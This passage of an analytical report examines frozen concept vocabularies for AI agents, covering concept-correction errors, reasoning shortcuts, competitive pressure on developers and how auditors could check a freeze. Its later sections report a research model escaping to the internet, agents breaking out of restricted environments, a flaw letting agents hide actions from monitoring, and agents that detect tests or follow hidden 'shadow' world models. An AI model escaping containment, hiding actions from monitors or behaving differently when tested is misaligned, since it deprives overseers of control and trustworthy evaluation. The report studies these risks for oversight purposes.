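A simpler example than theirs shows how correcting a score can cause errors. Suppose the right repair depends only on whether a machine hums, and "hums" is an official concept. The first stage gets the humming score wrong for one machine in ten, but a side channel flags exactly those machines, and the second stage reverses the score whenever there is a flag. The robot is always right. Both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions hold, because the concept determines the right repair, and the score and flag together contain all the information about it. If a person corrects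 every wrong score, the flags stay on, so the second stage reverses the corrected scores and the robot fails on one machine in ten.

Verghese and colleagues also point out that people rarely correct everything, since a model may have hundreds of concepts and a busy supervisor will check only a few. They trained models on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's exercise, correcting all 50 improved the predictions slightly, but in 91.2 percent of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

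They then added a penalty for any single correction that makes the answer worse. That reduced the figure to 51.4 percent, while average accuracy fell only from 78.2 to 78.1 percent. The harms were small. At the worst point along the way, the error had risen by an average of 0.0054 without the penalty and 0.0004 with it. Harm was more common when a list left out more of what mattered, so a designer whose frozen ontology has large gaps should expect human corrections to be less reliable.

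This problem might be worse for an agent, although none of these experiments tested one. A wrong bird label affects a single photograph, but an agent that acts on a bad mix of corrected and uncorrected concepts can end up in a situation its training did not cover.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Leakage adds information to a concept that still means roughly what it should. In a reasoning shortcut, the concepts mean the wrong thing, but the system still follows its rules and gets the right answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reviews reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network that recognizes concepts with written rules for reasoning about them.

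Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its designers train its network on pictures labeled only "stop" or "go". The network may learn to turn on "red light" for either a red light or a pedestrian, and never to turn on "pedestrian". The car still stops whenever it should, so its score on the training task is perfect.

This training settles little about how the network uses the two concepts. "Pedestrian" and "red light" are each either present or absent, which gives four situations. When the road is clear, the network has to turn both concepts off, or the car would stop. In each of the other three situations, it can turn on either concept or both. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of using the concepts that give perfect driving, and only one of them matches what the words mean.

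The mistake appears when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues imagine a new rule that in an emergency the car may proceed if there are no pedestrians on the street. The car detects a pedestrian but activates only the "red light" concept, so it infers that the street has no pedestrians and drives on. More test pictures of ordinary driving would not have revealed the mistake, because in those the wrong concepts and the right ones lead to the same decision.

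This matters for any goal or safety proof that uses official concepts. A verifier could correctly prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is on, but this would not show that the car stops for people on the road. Freezing the vocabulary and the rules would preserve the error, because both are what the designer intended and the fault is in how the words connect to the world.

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves by marking every pedestrian and every red light in the training pictures. Marconato and colleagues note that such labels are usually unavailable, and that finding effective remedies that don't require extensive labeling remains an open problem. Training on several tasks with different rules can also help. In the car example, pictures of the emergency rule in use would eliminate many of the 26 wrong solutions.

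Reasoning shortcuts also limit how well yes-or-no values prevent hidden information. The car's concepts are all yes-or-no, but the final answers influenced their training, so "red light" could take on a second meaning even without decimal values to encode it.

### Symbols that language cannot rewrite

If training on final answers can change what a concept means, a designer might protect the concepts from that training. *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models* (Fang, preprint, July 2026) tests such a protection on simulated agents that move around a grid or a desktop with colored objects.

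Fang's system turns what the agent sees into 32 numbers, then uses a fixed random rule to turn those numbers into one of 64 symbols. A separate program, which stands in for a language model, supplies the names of objects. Fang prevents these names from changing the symbols or the networks that produce them. The system instead keeps a table of how often each name has occurred with each symbol and looks up the most frequent one.

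Fang therefore protects the symbols from language, but the networks that feed the symbol layer can still learn from what the agent observes, so the physical situations that trigger a symbol may change. No designer chose the symbols for their meaning, and nobody could write a goal in them without first finding out what each one responds to.

Without the protection, names and symbols interfered with each other. In the standard version, training on names left the system using only about two of its 64 symbols. Changes meant to prevent this collapse kept more symbols in use, but the system then named fewer than 10 percent of objects correctly (chance was 2.8 percent). With protected symbols, accuracy in the same experiment was about 50 percent. In 32 further runs with the table of names, the symbols never collapsed, and the table gave the right name 79 to 100 percent of the time.

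Fang concludes that language training can't safely enter a layer of discrete symbols and that better tuning would not help, but the evidence covers only six versions of one training technique on a small task. In a side test, letting feedback from names adjust the features before the symbol layer raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points over three runs, so shutting language out completely may reduce accuracy.

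When two kinds of object trigger the same symbol, Fang's full system divides it into new ones. With 36 objects, the full system named 97.2 percent correctly, while a version that could not divide symbols named 22.2 percent. The lower figure is eight objects out of 36, which is what we would expect if all the objects had shared eight symbols and the table could name only one object for each. This is the preprint's most relevant result for frozen ontologies, because it shows that the system's success with "protected" symbols depends on being allowed to add more of them.

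These numbers measure how well the system names objects. Fang doesn't compare the agents with leading robot systems and explicitly makes no claim of competitive performance on any practical task. The teacher was a script that knew where each object was, and the largest tests had a few dozen objects. One experiment tested whether guidance from language helps the agent learn to predict its surroundings. It found an advantage of 1.2 points, which could easily be chance.

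The design also leaves the agent's predictions outside the protected layer, because the system predicts an action's effects from the 32 numbers rather than the 64 symbols. An inspector who read every symbol would still not see everything the predictions depend on, so Fang's system has, by design, what this report calls a shadow world model. To measure how much capability an agent loses when its ontology is protected, an experimenter would have to make the agent predict and plan from the symbols alone.

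## Whether developers would keep the restriction under competition

An agent's ontology stays frozen only as long as its developer wants it to, and a developer who is losing customers may stop wanting it. The Arbital commenter who called such restrictions "clearly doomed" was relying on an argument of roughly this form:

- A frozen agent performs worse than an unfrozen one.
- Some rivals use unfrozen agents.
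- Buyers and governments choose the agent that performs better.
- Nobody can make every developer keep the freeze.
- Developers who freeze their agents will therefore give up the freeze or lose the market.

How much performance an agent loses under the restriction depends on the task. AlphaZero lost little or nothing by using fixed rules for chess, and a warehouse agent loses little if someone checks the incoming goods. In open-world tasks the loss can be large, and it may grow as agents that can revise their world models get better at forming concepts.

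Some rivals would probably operate without a freeze. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programs will never threaten the leading companies, but the argument requires only one strong competitor without a freeze.

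The claim about buyers is too general, because some buyers pay for predictability. DEC wanted XCON to produce orders that its factories could build. A hospital that has tested a program doesn't want it to behave differently next month. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote in a 2019 discussion paper that the learning software it had cleared typically used "locked" algorithms, which don't change with use. Manufacturers accepted this restriction in a competitive market, but they had little choice, since they can't sell such software without the agency's permission. They can also submit a new version with new concepts, so the freeze lasts only from one approval to the next.

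Governments sometimes press developers to loosen restrictions instead. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article that relays Politico, reports that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain offensive uses of its tools. That restriction concerned uses rather than concepts, but the case shows that a powerful buyer can penalize a developer as well as take its business elsewhere.

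### When keeping the freeze pays

Suppose a developer would gain a yearly profit of G by dropping the freeze. Let p be the yearly chance of a serious accident without the freeze and q the chance with it. Let L be what an accident costs the developer, including damages and lost customers, and A the extra yearly cost of getting regulators to approve an agent whose concepts change. A developer who cares only about profit keeps the freeze if

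(p − q)L + A > G

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company's agents run waterworks. Freezing their world models lowers the chance of an accident from 3 percent to 0.5 percent a year, and an accident does 600 million dollars of damage. Approvals for an unfrozen agent would cost 2 million a year. Dropping the freeze would bring in 8 million a year while all rivals keep theirs, and 20 million once the rivals have dropped it, because a company that still has a frozen agent then loses customers.

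| Rivals' agents | Share of the damage the company pays | Profit lost by keeping the freeze (millions) | Costs avoided by keeping it (millions) | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen | One third | 8 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Drop |
| Frozen | All | 8 | 15 + 2 = 17 | Keep |
| Unfrozen | One third | 20 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Drop |
| Unfrozen | All | 20 | 15 + 2 = 17 | Drop |

If the company pays only a third of the damage, it drops the freeze whatever its rivals do. If it pays for all of the damage, it prefers to match its rivals, so the industry could settle with every agent frozen or with none. The company would then keep the freeze without being forced to, as long as it had good reason to believe that its rivals would keep theirs.

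The accident term applies to AI companies. Anthropic filed a prospectus for a stock market listing in October 2026, and according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company acknowledges that people could sue it over harm caused by its models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and finances. But a company can't lose more than it has. If the waterworks company were worth only 40 million dollars, the accident term would be at most 1 million a year, however much damage an accident did. Many advocates of freezing worry about catastrophes that no company could pay for.

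The calculation also assumes that the freeze prevents accidents, but a frozen agent can cause them too if it has no way to represent a new hazard. Then q may be larger than p. Because courts would reward whatever reduces accidents, liability would in that case be another reason to drop the freeze.

### A race with a single winner

In the waterworks market, a company that comes second still earns something. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a harsher contest, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and only the first to finish wins.

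Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the "enmity" between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

The model doesn't include ontologies, but we can read s as how strictly a team keeps its freeze. Dropping the freeze completely then adds 1 to a team's score. With µ = 2, the strongest possible team is ahead of the weakest by twice that amount. If the freeze reduces capability by twice as much relative to the differences between teams, µ falls to 1.

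Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth es more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the cut gains it εes/µ. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal, at

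s = µ/(en)

or at s = 1 if that is lower. With two teams and e = 1, they keep the freeze fully at µ = 2. At µ = 1, they keep only half of it, and the chance of a disaster goes from zero to 50 percent. In this model, whether developers keep a freeze therefore depends heavily on its capability cost.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows everyone's capability, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. When the leader's safety is s, the second team would have to lower its own to s − Δ to overtake. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. It gains nothing by overtaking if Δ is at least es, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/e and keep its lead.

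The table gives the chance of a disaster at µ = 2, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. If everyone's capability is public, the same change raises the risk from 8 to 19 percent.

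In this model, companies' knowledge of where they stand against rivals generally makes things worse too. Public benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 show every company how far ahead or behind it is, so they could encourage companies to drop a freeze. Secrecy might reduce this pressure, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it can hinder the trust that agreements require, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists secrecy among the harms of racing because it makes public debate about the risks harder. An inspector might avoid part of this conflict by publishing whether each company keeps its freeze but not how well its agents perform.

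The leader's formula supports the reply in the Arbital thread that an organization with a large lead can keep a restriction. With e = 1, a team can keep the freeze in full if its lead equals the capability lost to the freeze. But the race is a single event in this model. If a frozen agent falls further behind each year, its developer will eventually lose even a large lead.

*Racing to the precipice* also assumes that full safety removes all risk, which nobody has shown for a frozen ontology. Its other assumption is that a disaster harms all teams equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race of many rounds in which safe participants pay a cost and advance more slowly, but only participants who act unsafely bear the risk. This model is closer to an ordinary product market, where a company whose agent fails loses its own customers.

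The results of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) largely fit the pessimistic argument. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done and chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. A freeze that greatly reduces an agent's capability tends to put its developer behind. However, the participants had no regulators, customers or reputations to consider, so the result is better evidence of the temptation to choose the unsafe option than of what a company would do.

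Lower enmity reduces every risk in the table that isn't already zero. With five teams that know no team's capability, halving enmity cuts the risk from 60 to 20 percent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study one way to lower enmity, a promise by companies to share extremely large profits. If companies made that promise, losing the race would matter less to them, and so would the capability they give up by freezing an agent.

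### Do restricted systems always lose?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern makes the competitive argument about a different restriction. A "tool AI" only answers questions, like a map program that suggests a route, and people decide what to do. An agent AI acts on its own. Gwern thinks agents will outcompete tools for two reasons.

One reason developers might drop the restriction is economic. If a human supervisor takes up half the time of each trading decision, improving the trading program can at most double the speed of the whole process. The human may eventually make the results worse as well. Gwern writes that in "advanced chess", where people played with the help of programs, wins by around 2007 came increasingly from mistakes by the opposing human, some as trivial as a wrong click.

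The other reason is that acting improves learning. An agent can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each and what new data to collect. AlphaGo reached a professional level by learning from records of human games, and became superhuman by playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent with enough experience should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always choose not to act.

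Much of this carries over to frozen ontologies. An agent that may revise its concepts can also leave them alone, so given enough experience it should at least match a frozen one. The point about human supervisors applies to revisions that need approval. For Pan and colleagues' agent, reviewing the withdrawn concepts would take about eight times as long as playing the games at a human pace, so even instant play would shorten the total time by only 11 percent.

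Unlike a tool AI, a frozen agent can act, explore and gather data, so it keeps most of the advantages Gwern describes and loses only those that depend on new concepts. If its developer never changes the list, it doesn't have to wait for a person either. Trading firms already use restrictions of this kind, such as automatic limits on the orders a program may place, which add almost no delay.

The short proof also leaves out what a buyer can check. An unfrozen agent may leave its concepts alone today, but the buyer has no assurance that it will do so tomorrow. If buyers value that assurance more than the lost performance, the developer of a frozen agent has an advantage that a rival can't match without freezing its own agent.

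Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but adds that "the pressure will always be there". The essay also links to a 2019 report in which Eric Drexler argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

### Anthropic's changed commitment

The closest evidence from AI companies concerns a promise to hold back dangerous models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

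In Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic began separating what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations alone. Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

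The new policy commits the company to delaying a highly capable model in two situations:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such a case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

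These closely match the two ways of keeping a freeze in the calculations above. A leading company can use its lead to make room for safety, and a company that expects its rivals to be careful can be careful too. The policy contains no firm commitment for a close race with careless rivals, which is the case the pessimistic argument is about.

Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed tests that could not settle whether a model was dangerous, slow government action, and safeguards that a single company might find impossible to provide. It also reported that it had been using its existing "ASL-3" safeguards on its own, at reasonable cost, since May 2025. So the company kept the restrictions it could manage and loosened its promise about more demanding ones. If developers treated frozen ontologies the same way, they would keep them mainly where they lost little by doing so.

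Critics dispute whether a promise was ever worth much if the company that made it could rewrite it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, likewise say the old version contained a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the Wall Street Journal oversimplified but was not wrong when it attributed the change to competitive pressure.

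Anthropic has since moved a little in the other direction. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, retains a sentence added in April that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, though this does not commit it to pausing.

Anthropic's prospectus discusses competition more directly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports the filing's warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that the company won't slow frontier AI development on its own and will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. A company with that plan could hardly forbid its most advanced systems to revise their concepts, although it could still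 sell agents with fixed concepts for narrower work.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's response to a security incident in September 2026 is evidence that companies don't always put speed first. The company halted the training of its strongest models because a research model had exploited a faulty setting to reach the internet, though only to a limited extent. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then set teams of agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

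Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies accepted delays during intense competition.

A temporary pause is still weak evidence that a company would accept a permanent handicap. A company that pauses for 11 days is 11 days behind and may catch up, but a frozen agent can fall further behind the longer the freeze lasts. If it lost 1 percent of its relative performance every month, it would be about 0.4 percent behind after 11 days and 45 percent behind after five years.

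A pause also follows an incident that everyone can see, and it ends when the company has fixed the fault. A freeze has to last through years in which nothing goes wrong, when people can see its drawbacks but not its benefits. The pauses protected the companies too, because their agents had been breaking out of the companies' systems.

The restriction OpenAI kept after the pause is more informative than the pause itself. OpenAI resumed training with internet access blocked, which may deprive its agents of useful practice. If OpenAI kept that restriction for years while its competitors trained their agents online, this would be much better evidence that a company can tolerate a lasting handicap.

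### Rules for everyone and how to check them

A law that made every developer freeze its agents would remove most of the competitive disadvantage. In the waterworks example, it would cut the profit lost by keeping the freeze from 20 million dollars to 8 million. A government could also require developers to pay for all the damage their agents do and to carry insurance for it. Or it could buy only frozen agents for its own waterworks. These measures would not bind developers in other countries. Anthropic recommends that countries harmonize their rules for frontier AI to avoid a race to the bottom.

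Existing laws do little to make developers keep the restriction. Anthropic says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU AI Act require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could promise in its framework to freeze an agent's world model, but the requirement to publish a framework leaves the choice of the agent's internal concepts to the developer.

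Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", except for changes the provider planned and had assessed beforehand. These duties do not apply yet. When they do, they will add to the approval cost A for some agents that keep changing. But the trigger for a new assessment is a change in the system's intended purpose or its compliance with the law. Adding concepts doesn't necessarily cause such a change, which can also occur while the system's concepts stay the same.

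An auditor could easily check whether the official model has changed by computing a cryptographic hash of its file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the code is the same a year later, so is the list of concepts. The auditor would still have to establish that the agent really uses that file, that the official terms still refer to the same things, and that no shadow world model guides the agent's decisions.

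An auditor can test the last point by planting an error. The auditor takes a copy of the pump robot and changes its official model so that servicing a pump appears to cause failures. A robot guided by that model would stop servicing pumps, so if it continues, it is relying on something else. If a shadow model overrides the official one in 1 percent of decisions, testing 300 randomly chosen decisions gives the auditor a 95 percent chance of catching at least one override. But tests in dry weather will not reveal a shadow model that affects decisions only in the rainy season. The agent may also behave differently when it detects a test, and Anthropic expects that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect tests.

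Such tests require access to the running system, which outside reviewers often lack. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, external reviewers assess the company's risk report and have 30 days to comment on it. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, looked at OpenAI's internal systems in a 2026 pilot review. The Straits Times reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. An agent with that many unmonitored actions could keep notes in its own vocabulary while the official file stayed the same.

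Lawmakers would also have to define a change of ontology. Anthropic has revised its definition of one threshold, for AI that automates research, twice since February, and writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A definition that covers only the official file would be easy to enforce but also to evade, while one that covers everything the agent has learned would forbid it to remember even minor facts, such as that a particular pump is noisy.
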